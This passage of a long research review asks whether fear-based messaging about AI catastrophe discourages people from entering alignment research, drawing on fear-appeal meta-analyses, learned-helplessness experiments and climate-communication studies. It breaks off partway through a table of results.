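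Bigsby and Albarracín put the share of real variation at only 23%, which would mean almost no fear appeals did worse. The analyses include so many of the same studies that the difference may come partly from the method of calculation. Until someone resolves this, we can infer little about how often individual fear appeals backfire from the finding that they don't on average.

### A stricter test with six experiments

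*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) reached a much less favourable conclusion about fear. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently, with a separate group for each combination of high and low, and that measured what people did rather than what they thought or intended. Six experiments qualified.

In those six studies, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and encouraging information about efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). Ferrara and colleagues interpret the EPPM as predicting this pattern. Peters and colleagues advised campaigners to use threatening messages only if pilot studies had shown that their campaign raises efficacy.

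*Reactions to threatening health messages* reports the nearest thing to a backfire effect in any of these meta-analyses. When efficacy was low, threat had a negative effect that fell just short of statistical significance. Frightened people who saw no good response seemed to act slightly less than people who weren't frightened, but chance could explain the difference. A larger set of experiments might confirm that such messages backfire, or the effect might disappear.

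Inclusion rules explain much of the disagreement between Peters and Tannenbaum and colleagues. On the website Sciencer (2016), Peters argued that earlier reviewers had not been rigorous enough in choosing studies. He wrote that only experiments that also raise people's confidence in dealing with a threat can show whether fear works. Finding that fear has no effect on people who feel helpless does not show whether it would move people who feel capable.

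Tannenbaum and colleagues accepted a much wider range of experiments. Unlike Peters, they would include an experiment that frightened some students, never mentioned a remedy and asked them straight afterwards about their attitudes. Attitudes are usually easier to change than behaviour. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' own results, for example, messages that stressed only how severe a danger was improved attitudes and intentions but may have had no effect on behaviour.

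Measuring behaviour can't fully explain the difference, though, because Tannenbaum and colleagues found a clear effect on behaviour (interval 0.24 to 0.63) when messages stressed both severity and susceptibility. Some of the difference probably comes from the low-efficacy groups. Many people in Tannenbaum and colleagues' experiments who heard nothing about a remedy would have known of one anyway, whereas an experimenter who sets out to create a low-efficacy group may tell people that the remedy is poor.

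Neither set of inclusion rules is clearly better. Peters and colleagues tested the question that matters for the EPPM, but they had only six experiments, so one unusual result could change the answer. Tannenbaum and colleagues had enough data to estimate an average precisely, but that average combines people with very different beliefs about efficacy.

The studies agree that frightening messages work better when they offer an effective response, but disagree about whether they achieve anything without one. A recruiter might see both results in her own audience if a bleak talk left students saying they were more interested in alignment research, as in Tannenbaum and colleagues' average, but produced no more applications.

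### The 2018 dispute

Peters, Ruiter and Kok restated their case with two colleagues in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (Kok, Peters et al., 2018), a critique that divided the field. They concluded that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals, and complained that health psychologists were promoting them anyway. They argued that frightening people changes their behaviour only in rare circumstances, because people who don't feel able to cope with a threat react defensively.

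Other researchers published at least seven replies. In one of them, *Investigating Belief Falsehood. Fear Appeals Do Change Behavior in Experimental Laboratory Studies*, White and Albarracín (2018) rejected the claim that no scientific data showed a positive effect on behaviour. Albarracín had worked on Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis and would work on the 2022 one. Much of the debate is therefore between two groups who are also defending their own rules for choosing experiments.

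In a reply, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018), Malouff identified two premises in the critique. The first is that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals changing health behaviour in people without high self-efficacy. The second is that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. If both are true, frightening pictures on cigarette packets shouldn't work.

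Malouff agreed with Kok and colleagues that experiments are valuable and that behaviour is the most important outcome, but disagreed about how much self-efficacy smokers have and what it takes to show causation. He also thought prevention mattered, since a warning may stop people who have never smoked from starting.

Applying the critique to alignment research would raise the same difficulty. People who accept every number in the meta-analyses could still predict that bleak messages will fail if they think prospective researchers feel helpless, or work if they think those researchers feel confident. Settling the disagreement would require measuring how much efficacy prospective researchers feel before they hear the message.

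### Why non-compliance isn't avoidance

The conjecture about alignment research is that frightened people who see no remedy turn away from the subject. The meta-analyses can't test this, because they measure whether people accept or follow the advice. A student who has decided to work on AI policy instead and one who can no longer bear to read about AI would both say they don't intend to apply for an alignment fellowship.

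People can also follow the advice and still avoid the subject. Someone might get vaccinated and then refuse to read anything more about the disease, and an experimenter would record the message as a success. So the effect of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement is evidence against backfire, but some people who saw those messages may still have avoided the subject.

Experiments also make it hard to avoid the message, because the experimenter puts it in front of people who have agreed to take part, while a student who hears about AI catastrophe on a podcast can switch it off. Researchers also measured the outcome on the same day as the message in about four-fifths of the samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues compared delays. A student who gradually stops following news about AI over several months would look engaged in a same-day measurement.

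Researchers asked people how afraid they were in only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis. In those samples, the frightening messages raised fear by d = 1.00, so they generally did frighten people.

Research on driving campaigns shows that fear can be a poor guide to behaviour. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, combined 13 experiments and found that threatening messages about driving greatly increased fear, with a correlation of 0.64. Yet Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of only 0.11 for messages about driving safety, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Drivers who were frightened but didn't change may have been controlling their fear, as the EPPM would predict, or they may have thought they already drove well.

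Recent research hasn't closed this gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, covers 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024. Only one measured behaviour. In that experiment, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and equally many people in each group got vaccinated.

The review reports that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on how people searched for and processed information. People who are defensively avoiding a subject should look for less information about it, so this counts against the idea that frightening messages usually drive people away. But vaccines are a well-known remedy that people can get in an afternoon. Fear may make people curious when they expect to find a solution but make them turn away when they don't.

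### Measuring avoidance directly

According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach distinguished three reactions in the 1950s: avoiding thoughts about a topic, becoming aggressive towards the person raising it, and defensive avoidance. Defensive avoidance included failing to recall the message, losing interest in the topic, and denying or minimising the threat. Researchers can measure some of these directly, for instance by testing recall. Loss of interest is harder to attribute to defensive avoidance, because people also lose interest in things that have never frightened them.

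In 1987 Patricia Rippetoe and Ronald Rogers, who developed PMT, published an experiment on how people cope with a health threat. They looked at responses such as avoidance and fatalism as well as intentions to follow the advice. *When Cigarette Smoking Meets COVID-19* reports that participants with higher self-efficacy and response efficacy felt less afraid. The EPPM predicts this, but other researchers have found that people with higher response efficacy were more afraid, and few have tested the prediction.

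*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a more recent attempt. Moussaoui and two colleagues paid adults in Mexico and Chile who had at least one unhealthy habit, such as smoking or not exercising, to take an online Red Cross course. Some watched only videos about the diseases their habits could cause. Others also got practical advice, such as how to do squats or judge a serving of vegetables, either before or after the videos. The final sample had 230 people.

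Neither the advice nor its position made any detectable difference. People who saw only the frightening videos were about as likely to intend to change as people who also got the advice, and no more likely to report defensive reactions. This appears to count against both hypotheses, since even under the weak one, the advice should have helped.

But the experiment gave the advice little chance to help. Participants' average rating for perceived efficacy was 17.55 on a scale from 4 to 20, so most were already confident that healthier habits would protect them and that they could adopt them. They also reported very little desire to avoid thinking about the diseases, averaging 1.54 on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample was large enough to detect a medium effect but not a small one. An audience that had nearly given up, as some of Yudkowsky's readers had, might have responded differently.

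Participants with lower perceived efficacy were more likely to say that they didn't want to think about the diseases (correlation −0.30), and those who didn't want to think about them had much weaker intentions to change (−0.52). Perceived threat had almost no relationship with wanting to avoid the subject (−0.05).

In the COVID-19 study of 164 people, low efficacy also predicted avoidance and fear did not. Neither study shows that low efficacy causes avoidance, because people who don't want to think about a disease may learn less about how to prevent it and so rate their efficacy lower. But if fear combined with hopelessness drove people away, the most threatened people should have avoided the subject more, at least among those with little hope. Neither study found any sign of this, though the Red Cross sample included few hopeless people.

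The results for denial were stranger, because confident people seemed to deny the danger more, and people who denied it had slightly stronger intentions to change. The questions about denial were also unreliable. The average score was 3.86 out of 5, which would mean that most participants thought the course exaggerated even though they planned to follow it. The scores may have been reversed, with high numbers meaning less denial. The correlations would then make sense, and confident people would have been less defensive on every measure.

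Other research suggests that defensive reactions don't always stop people from acting. Moussaoui and colleagues cite a study of smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States, in which those who reacted more angrily to the warnings on cigarette packets were slightly more likely to try to quit. In an experiment by Blondé and Girandola, greater fear made people more persuaded but also more defensive, in that they thought themselves less at risk than others.

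This conflicts with the EPPM, in which a person can't be in danger control and fear control at once. It also means that recruiters can't infer disengagement from hostility alone. A student who complains that a talk on AI extinction was manipulative may still go home and read about alignment research. The reader who compared the alignment community to a doomsday cult in 2022 had read the post and the comments.

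Researchers can study avoidance without relying on self-reports by measuring attention. *Reactions to threatening health messages* cites brain-imaging studies in which the people most at risk paid the least attention to threatening messages. That looks more like avoidance than anything in the meta-analyses. But the studies were of people whose own habits put them at risk, such as smokers, who have a reason to look away from criticism of something they enjoy. A student considering alignment research has usually done nothing to cause the danger.

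Hopelessness may depend partly on how a message ends. Prentice-Dunn, Floyd and Flournoy varied whether people read about a serious threat before or after reading how to cope with it. Those who read about the threat first expressed less hopelessness, but their intentions were no different. An experiment that measured only intentions, like most of those in the meta-analyses, would not have detected this effect of order.

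## What does research on learned helplessness add?

In most fear-appeal experiments, people see one message and answer questions on the same day. Psychologists who study learned helplessness look at people and animals whose actions have repeatedly failed. Learned helplessness is passivity after bad events that one's actions could not affect.

### Dogs that could not stop a shock

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, trace the idea of learned helplessness to an accidental finding. Two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania noticed that dogs they had given unavoidable electric shocks later failed to learn to escape by simply jumping over a barrier.

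Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested whether a lack of control over shocks caused dogs' later failure to escape them. They strapped two groups of eight dogs into harnesses and gave each dog 64 shocks. Dogs in the first group could end a shock by pressing a panel with their heads. For the second group, the panels did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the first group's average for that trial. Eight more dogs received no shocks.

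A day later, the experimenters put every dog in a box with two compartments separated by a barrier. In each of ten trials, the lights went out, and ten seconds later the floor delivered a shock, which stopped if the dog jumped over the barrier.

| Earlier experience | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could stop | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
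| Matched shocks the dog could not stop | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The dogs that could stop the shocks by pressing a panel later did about as well in the box as dogs that had never been shocked. The matched dogs received the same amount of shock, but pressing the panel didn't work for them, so pain alone doesn't explain their passivity. They had pressed the panels at first but usually stopped after about 30 shocks. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that nothing they did would end a shock, and expected the same in the box.

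The passivity did not always last. In an earlier experiment, dogs escaped normally if 48 hours passed between the harness and the box. But when Seligman and Maier retested the six passive dogs a week later, five still failed on every trial. These dogs had already failed once in the box, which may have prolonged the effect.

Seligman and Maier also found that earlier success protected dogs from helplessness. Nine dogs that learned to jump the barrier before they went into the harness pressed the panels that did not stop the shock more than other dogs did, and they still escaped from the box afterwards. Dogs that had already become passive needed practice to recover. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) got passive dogs to escape again by repeatedly forcing them to make the movement that ended the shock.

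### Noise and unsolvable puzzles

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, tested 96 psychology students instead of dogs, using a loud tone instead of shocks. Some students could stop the tone by pressing a button, some had a button that did nothing, and some skipped this stage. Everyone then tried a new device that stopped the tone when they slid a knob to the correct side. Students whose button had done nothing failed to stop the tone on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% and 11% for the other two groups.

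Hiroto didn't expose the two groups to the same amount of noise. Students with the useless button heard five seconds each time, and those who could stop the noise heard an average of 1.4 seconds. The two groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant, which makes it less likely that the extra noise explains the difference.

Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, corrected this by matching the noise, and also tested whether failure at one kind of task would affect another. Some students heard tones they couldn't stop. Others worked on puzzles while the experimenter called their answers right or wrong on a fixed schedule, whatever they chose. Alignment research resembles the puzzles more than the noise. Each student then got either the sliding knob or a set of anagrams.

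Students who had failed at the first task did worse at the second in three of the four combinations. The exception was unsolvable puzzles followed by anagrams, perhaps the combination most like research. Hiroto and Seligman repeated that experiment with four puzzles instead of three and found the effect. Because they changed the procedure after a null result and had only eight students in each group, this is fairly weak evidence.

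Later experiments have produced conflicting results about the cause of learned helplessness and sometimes about its effect. The sociologist Peggy Thoits called the experimental evidence inconsistent on whether people give up or try harder. Several articles in the *Journal of Personality* challenged the assumption that people must notice their lack of control before it affects them. Tennen, Drum and colleagues (1982) tested this assumption directly in two studies, reported in *Learned helplessness and the detection of contingency*. Silver, Wortman and Klos (1982), in *Cognitions, affect, and behavior following uncontrollable outcomes*, responded to the challenge by examining the methods of these and earlier experiments. If people can do worse without noticing that their actions make no difference, fatigue or annoyance might explain some of the results.

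In *Learned helplessness and learned prevalence* (2014), Teodorescu and Erev found that helplessness was related to how often exploring had been rewarded, but not to how much control people thought they had. Hew and Bramley found nearly the opposite in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, a preregistered experiment with 93 people.

Hew and Bramley's participants played an online game in which they moved sliders to keep a target value within a rewarded range. During training, half of them had weak and erratic influence over the target. All participants then played with the same reliable controls. Those who had started with poor control made about 4.6 fewer moves per round, out of a possible 30, an effect of about d = 0.55 based on the test statistic. The size of the rewarded range did not detectably affect how often people moved the sliders.

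The two explanations have different implications for alignment researchers. If frequent rewards keep people trying, a researcher whose experiments usually produce something publishable may persist even if she doubts that they reduce the danger. If control keeps them trying, she may need to see that her choices change something she cares about.

Experimenters can't ethically do to people what Seligman and Maier did to dogs. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* points out that its participants could leave whenever they wished, which greatly weakens any sense of having no control. An alignment researcher can leave too, and giving up would often mean taking another job, which an experimenter watching for passivity would not count as helplessness.

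### "I can't do it" and "nobody can"

Hiroto and Seligman asked students who had worked on the rigged puzzles why they had failed. On seven-point scales, the students gave an average rating of 4.9 to the statement that they couldn't solve the puzzles and 4.31 to the statement that the puzzles had no solution. The original theory treated these two beliefs alike.

*Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) distinguishes personal helplessness, in which a person believes that she can't control an outcome but others could, from universal helplessness, in which she believes that nobody can. "I am not good enough for alignment research" is an example of the first, and "alignment cannot be solved in time" of the second. In the language of fear appeals, personal helplessness is low self-efficacy and universal helplessness is low response efficacy.

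Abramson and colleagues proposed that the effects depend on how a person explains her lack of control. Her self-esteem falls if she blames an internal cause, meaning something about herself, but not if she blames an external one. If she thinks the cause is stable, she expects to remain helpless, and if she thinks it is temporary, she expects to recover. A global cause affects much of her life, while a specific one affects only this kind of task.

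| Explanation | Type of cause | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not clever enough for hard technical work" | Internal, stable, global | Lasting loss of effort in many areas and lower self-esteem |
| "I haven't learned enough machine learning yet" | Internal, temporary, specific | A setback in alignment research that ends as she learns |
| "Nobody can solve alignment in time" | External, stable, specific | Lasting loss of effort on alignment, with self-esteem intact |
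| "Nothing anyone does about anything will matter now" | External, stable, global | Lasting loss of effort in many areas, with self-esteem intact |

According to *The effects of the performance and gender of relevant peers*, a thesis on the two kinds of helplessness, universally helpless people try less, learn less well and are often depressed. So the theory predicts that both kinds reduce effort and may lower mood, but that only the belief "I am not good enough" makes people think less of themselves.

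Research on learned helplessness goes beyond the EPPM, in which low self-efficacy and low response efficacy both lead a frightened person to fear control. A student who blames her own ability may also stop trying at other difficult work. One who thinks alignment is impossible for everyone could drop it and work on AI policy instead, much as MIRI shifted its effort in 2024.

One experiment supports part of this. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, depressed students worked on unsolvable problems and then on anagrams. Those who blamed their failure on the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence did much better on the anagrams. The researchers concluded that failure harms later performance when it reduces people's belief in their own competence.

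But the anagrams were a new task, and a student who thinks the first problems were too hard has no reason to expect the anagrams to be. Someone who concludes that alignment is too hard would still be working on the same problem if she stayed in the field, so the experiment can't show that blaming the problem would help her persist.

Calling universal helplessness a psychological problem raises another difficulty. The experimenters had built the equipment, so they knew that the dogs couldn't stop the shocks in the harness but could escape them in the box, where giving up was a mistake. Nobody knows whether alignment can be solved in time. If it can't, a person who stops trying may have judged the situation correctly.

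### Passivity as the default

Maier and Seligman reversed part of their theory in 2016, after decades of research on the brain. They originally thought that animals learn to be helpless. They now think that prolonged bad events make animals passive without any learning, and that animals instead learn that they have control, which prevents the passivity.

The 1967 results fit both the original theory, in which only uncontrollable shocks do lasting harm, and the revision, in which shocks cause passivity unless the animal discovers that it can stop them. Under either version, dogs that had stopped the shocks by pressing a panel should escape normally.

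Baratta and colleagues describe the mechanism, which they and others worked out mostly in male rats. Long exposure to shocks strongly activates cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a structure in the brainstem. These cells release serotonin, which increases fear by acting on one part of the brain and inhibits escape by acting on another. If a rat can stop the shocks by turning a wheel, the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, detects that turning the wheel stops them and reduces the activity of the brainstem cells.

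The experimenters tested this by switching off the prefrontal region. The rats still learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual, but afterwards they behaved as if they had never had control. When the experimenters activated the region in rats that couldn't stop the shocks, those rats later escaped well. The protection therefore depends on the brain registering control rather than on control itself.

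This explains why the passivity usually lasts only two or three days, which is about how long the brainstem cells stay oversensitive. The protection from having had control lasts longer, and young rats that had learned to stop shocks still resisted the effects of uncontrollable ones 56 days later, as adults. The protection also carried over to other kinds of distress. Rats that had controlled shocks coped better a week later with defeat by another rat, in a different room with different experimenters.

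In female rats, control gave no such protection, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel as a habit, using a different brain circuit. Baratta and colleagues say nobody knows whether people show a similar sex difference. Some human evidence supports the general mechanism. In the brain-imaging study *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, people who had repeatedly heard sounds they couldn't control made less effort to avoid a new unpleasant sound. Their effort recovered when they regained control, especially in people with stronger activity in part of the same prefrontal region.

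The revision changes what a recruiter for alignment research should look for in a newcomer's past. The original theory held that she starts out expecting her efforts to work and that failures teach her otherwise, whereas the revised theory holds that having learned her efforts can work protects her from helplessness. If this protection carries over between situations in people as it does in male rats, a mathematician with years of successful proofs might withstand early failures in alignment better than a student who has rarely solved anything hard. This is a long extrapolation, and nobody has tested it on prospective alignment researchers.

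### Trying harder before giving up

The psychologists Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm proposed in 1975 that people who lose control of a situation first try harder, often angrily, and become passive only if they keep failing.

*Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems* tested this idea on undergraduates who tended to blame either themselves or outside causes for bad events. After one unsolvable problem, the self-blamers were more frustrated and hostile than the others and did better on the next task. After four, they felt more incompetent and did worse.

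This suggests that the effect of believing "I am not good enough" could change over time. A researcher with this belief might work evenings to catch up after her first failed project, then become discouraged after her fourth. A colleague who blames the difficulty of the problem might react less at first but persist longer. Anyone who surveyed both after three months could wrongly conclude that self-criticism helps people persist.

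Extra effort isn't always followed by giving up, however. In Hiroto's experiment, students who generally believed that they controlled what happened to them pressed a median of 21 times when their button did nothing, against 5.5 for students who tended to credit luck or other people. The first group was also quicker on the later task. Hiroto suggested that persistence may go with resistance to helplessness, though a confident personality could explain both.

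Yudkowsky says that in his own career he tried hardest before he burned out. This roughly fits the pattern Wortman and Brehm describe, though exhaustion alone could explain it.

### Reading that the work is hopeless

In these experiments, all the dogs and most of the students that became passive had first tried and failed themselves, whereas a newcomer who reads a pessimistic essay about alignment has only been told that trying won't help.

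In Hiroto and Seligman's experiment, one group of students heard the same tones as those with the useless button, but the experimenters asked them only to sit and listen. They later did about as well as students who had been able to stop the noise. Trying to stop the noise and failing seems to have made students passive, since hearing it without control was not enough to do so.

This result does not fit well with the 2016 theory, in which prolonged bad events cause passivity unless people learn that they have control. The listeners never learned that. Perhaps the noise was too mild to cause passivity, since they rated it only 3.14 out of 7 for unpleasantness. Either way, the result gives little reason to think that reading a frightening essay makes people helpless in the way that unsuccessful work might.

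Just being told that success depends on chance can reduce effort. Before Hiroto's students tried to stop a noise by sliding a knob, he told half of them that success depended on their skill and the other half that they were playing a guessing game. The guessing-game group responded more slowly and prevented the noise from starting on about 3 of the 18 trials, against about 6 for the skill group. But they were no more likely to let the noise run its full course.

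An experiment published in 1978 by Irvin Brown and Dillard Inouye suggests that people can also become discouraged by watching others fail. Students watched someone fail at anagrams, and those who thought this person was about as able as they were gave up sooner on their own anagrams than those who thought themselves more able. A pessimistic essay by a stranger may therefore matter less to a prospective alignment researcher than the failures of a friend with similar training. But the essay could matter more if she thinks its writer is much cleverer than she is, as many of Yudkowsky's readers probably did, because she may reason that she can't succeed where he failed.

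These results show only that people try less when they have reason to think trying won't work, which almost any theory of motivation predicts. Learned helplessness adds that the passivity carries over to situations where trying would work, and that people fail to notice when it does. Seligman and Maier's passive dogs sometimes jumped the barrier and ended the shock, then went back to enduring it on the next trial.

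Discouraged and helpless newcomers should react differently to a promising new alignment result. The discouraged newcomer should become more interested, while the helpless one would tend to dismiss the result or assume that it had nothing to do with her. Someone who declines alignment research but works hard at something else is probably discouraged rather than helpless.

The theory fits people who have worked for years on problems with little sign of progress better than it fits newcomers. These researchers have made many attempts of their own, and their results may have seemed unrelated to how hard they worked. They have also had time to move from the early effort to the later passivity that Wortman and Brehm describe. Theorists may be more prone to helplessness than people who run experiments on current models, because experiments at least produce results within weeks.

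Even for them, learned helplessness is only a loose fit. They chose the work, can leave it, and have usually had some successes, which should protect them according to the revised theory. The laboratory tasks lasted about an hour, and Hiroto and Seligman admitted they didn't know whether any helplessness persisted after the students left.

Among newcomers, the theory best fits people who have applied repeatedly for alignment jobs and been rejected, because they experienced those failures themselves. Garg responded to such rejections by studying the field's fellowships, which looks more like the early effort Wortman and Brehm describe than passivity. After further rejections, whether applicants keep trying might depend on how they explain them. 80,000 Hours partly blames a shortage of managers, which is an external and possibly temporary cause. An applicant who accepts that explanation has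 a reason to apply again next year, while one who decides that she isn't clever enough may stop applying for any demanding job.

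## Do the models still apply when the threat is collective and one person's effort barely counts?

PMT and the EPPM grew out of research on health messages, and health advice usually protects the person who follows it. A tetanus jab, for example, protects the person who gets it whether or not her neighbours get one.

Alignment research differs from vaccination because an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including the people who had worked to prevent it, and preventing one would benefit people who had done nothing. No single person's work will remove the danger. The recommended response is also a career rather than a single injection, and fear appeals have about half as much effect on repeated behaviors as on one-time ones. Experts disagree about whether the response works. A nurse can cite trials of a vaccine, but a recruiter who says that alignment can be solved in time is giving an opinion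 that MIRI, for one, has come to doubt.

These differences matter most for response efficacy, which PMT and the EPPM treat as a single belief that the action works. When thousands of people must act together, a person can believe that the action works and still think her own part in it is pointless.

### Believing in the group and believing that one matters to it

Albert Bandura, the psychologist who developed the concept of self-efficacy, extended it to groups as collective efficacy, the belief that a group acting together can deal with a danger. Bandura argued that people who share this belief put more effort into the group's work and keep going longer when results are slow. He didn't think adding up the members' confidence in themselves would measure collective efficacy, since a team of excellent players may know that they play badly together.

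In *Believing in "Making a Difference" to Collective Efforts*, Martijn van Zomeren, Tamar Saguy and Fabian Schellhaas (2013) distinguished collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed, from participative efficacy, the belief that one's own contribution will make a difference to that success. Participative efficacy predicted people's willingness to join collective action even after the researchers accounted for collective efficacy. These results are correlational, and they concern actions like protests, which take much less time than a research career.

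The mathematician considering Tsimerman's institute could easily hold one of the two beliefs without the other. She might be sure that the field will solve alignment whether or not she joins. Or she might think that the field will probably fail, but that it has so few people with her training that she would noticeably improve its chances.

How much difference one researcher can make depends partly on how likely a good outcome already is. Suppose her work would multiply the odds of a good outcome by 1.01. If the chance of a good outcome is 50%, she raises it by about 0.25 percentage points. If it is 1% or 99%, she raises it by only about 0.01 points. A speaker who calls either failure or success almost certain therefore gives the audience less reason to think their efforts matter.

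### Contributing less when it makes no difference

In *Dispensability of Member Effort and Group Motivation Losses* (1983), Norbert Kerr and Steven Bruun had people work in groups on a simple physical task in the laboratory and varied how they scored the group. Less able members tried less hard when only the best member's performance counted, and more able members tried less hard when only the worst member's performance counted. People reduced their effort when they thought the group's result didn't depend on it.

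Prospective alignment researchers may disagree about which of these scoring rules applies to the field. Someone who expects one brilliant idea to solve alignment has little reason to join unless she thinks she might be the one to have it, while someone who thinks the field needs thousands of careful experiments can expect hers to add to the total. Describing the work accurately could therefore change how much people think their effort matters, even if their view of their own ability stays the same.

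In *Illusions of Efficacy* (1989), Kerr reported that people in larger groups felt less able to influence the outcome, even when the game's rules gave them just as much influence as people in smaller groups. If this applies to careers, a programmer could feel less useful in a field of 5,000 than in one of 300, even if the larger field had better managers and she contributed more there.

Low perceived efficacy can be an excuse for not acting as well as a cause of it. Kerr and Cynthia Kaufman-Gilliland tested this in a 1997 paper whose title begins *"...and Besides, I Probably Couldn't Have Made a Difference Anyway"*, and argued that people who choose not to cooperate sometimes justify it by playing down how much their cooperation would have mattered. A student who wants the job at Amazon may likewise take it first and decide afterwards that alignment research was hopeless. A survey would then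 find that people with low efficacy stay out of the field, even though the decision came before the belief.

The participants in these experiments were mostly strangers playing in small groups for small stakes. None of them was frightened, so the experiments can't show how fear combines with people's sense that their own effort barely matters.

### Climate messages as a test of the threat models

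Climate change is a better comparison for that purpose, because it is a frightening danger that everyone shares and nobody can stop alone. Unlike with AI risk, people already know roughly how to reduce it, such as by burning less fossil fuel. If frightened people feel helpless about climate change, they have at least as much reason to feel helpless about alignment.

The well-known paper *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) warns against frightening climate messages, based on one study of images of climate change and another of icons that stand for it. Frightening pictures attracted people's attention but generally did little to make them feel personally engaged. Less threatening pictures, connected to everyday emotions and concerns, tended to engage people most. This fits the EPPM, but people who feel engaged may not act.

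Frightening images may also change the beliefs that are supposed to determine how people respond to fear. *On the Use of Imagery for Climate Change Engagement* compared several countries and found that pictures of climate impacts made the issue seem more important but made people feel less able to do anything about it. Pictures of future energy systems made people feel more able to act. Few if any pictures did both. If the same is true of talks about AI, describing the catastrophe vividly may make the audience feel less able to help prevent it.

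*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of 11 short exercises meant to encourage climate action, or to a passage from a novel. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Participants then rated their beliefs and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about diet and emissions on social media. They could also complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers had a real tree planted for each page.

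The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise. But people who had seen the message planted fewer trees than people who had read the novel. The message also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who already had doubts about climate change.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest learned helplessness as one explanation. Thinking about the scale of the danger may have made planting a few trees seem futile. If so, frightened people would do easy things, such as sharing a post, and avoid effortful ones. Alignment research takes a lot of effort, so recruiters would have reason to worry that fear puts people off it.

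The details of the experiment make this less convincing. The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people doing an online survey have limited patience. Two of these exercises weren't especially frightening. One was a flier inviting people to work together on reducing emissions, and the other asked participants to write a letter for a child to read in the future. When the researchers adjusted for time, five exercises increased tree planting, but the doom message did not. The experiment also didn't measure perceived efficacy or avoidance, which a direct test of the EPPM would need.

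In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the problem with time. They gave a further task to participants from six of the countries and analysed data from 3,055 of them. In each of 24 rounds, people could rest for ten seconds or spend the same ten seconds clicking boxes to earn a larger donation. The money went to a charity that reduces carbon emissions in half of the rounds and to one that provides food in the other half.

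People who read the doom message chose to work for the climate charity, relative to the food charity, about 3% more often than people who read the novel. This looks like the opposite of the tree-planting result. Cutler and colleagues suggest that the drop in tree planting came partly from the time the exercises took, and perhaps from including people who hadn't understood or paid attention to the tasks.

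Their own result is fragile too. The doom message had no reliable effect when they used a mathematical model to estimate each person's motivation from the same choices. They also tested 11 exercises without correcting for the number of tests, which gives roughly a 40% chance of at least one false positive if none of the exercises works. The two experiments give no good evidence that a frightening climate message makes people try either less or harder. Both used tasks that lasted minutes, whereas an alignment career lasts years.

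### Making the danger vivid

Distant dangers may also fail to move people because they seem abstract. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*. They showed American parents two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some parents read a factual report, some an AI-written letter from an imaginary person living in 2050, and some an AI-written letter from their own child as an adult.

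Parents who read either kind of letter felt more empathy for people living in 2050 than parents who read the report, but they were no more fearful, hopeful or motivated to act. Support for climate policies was practically identical in the two groups, and the letter readers were not significantly more likely to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. A letter from one's own child worked no better than a letter from a stranger.

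In an unplanned analysis, Powdthavee and colleagues found that parents who read the letters rated the good future as less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. The vivid account of the stakes may have made success seem harder to achieve. That would be a fall in something close to collective efficacy, since in the good future people had acted together.

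The experiment has a weakness that matters for research on avoidance. The researchers analysed only the 1,654 parents who opened both scenarios and excluded the 768 who skipped one or both. This left 659 people in the report group and 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If the groups started out about equal, far more people skipped part of the letters than part of the report. Some were probably bored or in a hurry, but the analysis would also have excluded anyone who turned away because the letter was upsetting, which is the reaction the EPPM is about.

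*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate way of making a distant risk vivid. Participants spent six or seven minutes writing a story about their own lives after some event, while an AI system that knew their circumstances suggested how to continue. The event was a 14-month wait for a specialist doctor after cuts to science funding in one experiment (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites in the other (894 people). Other participants read a professionally written story on the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

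| | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policies, against reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policies, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

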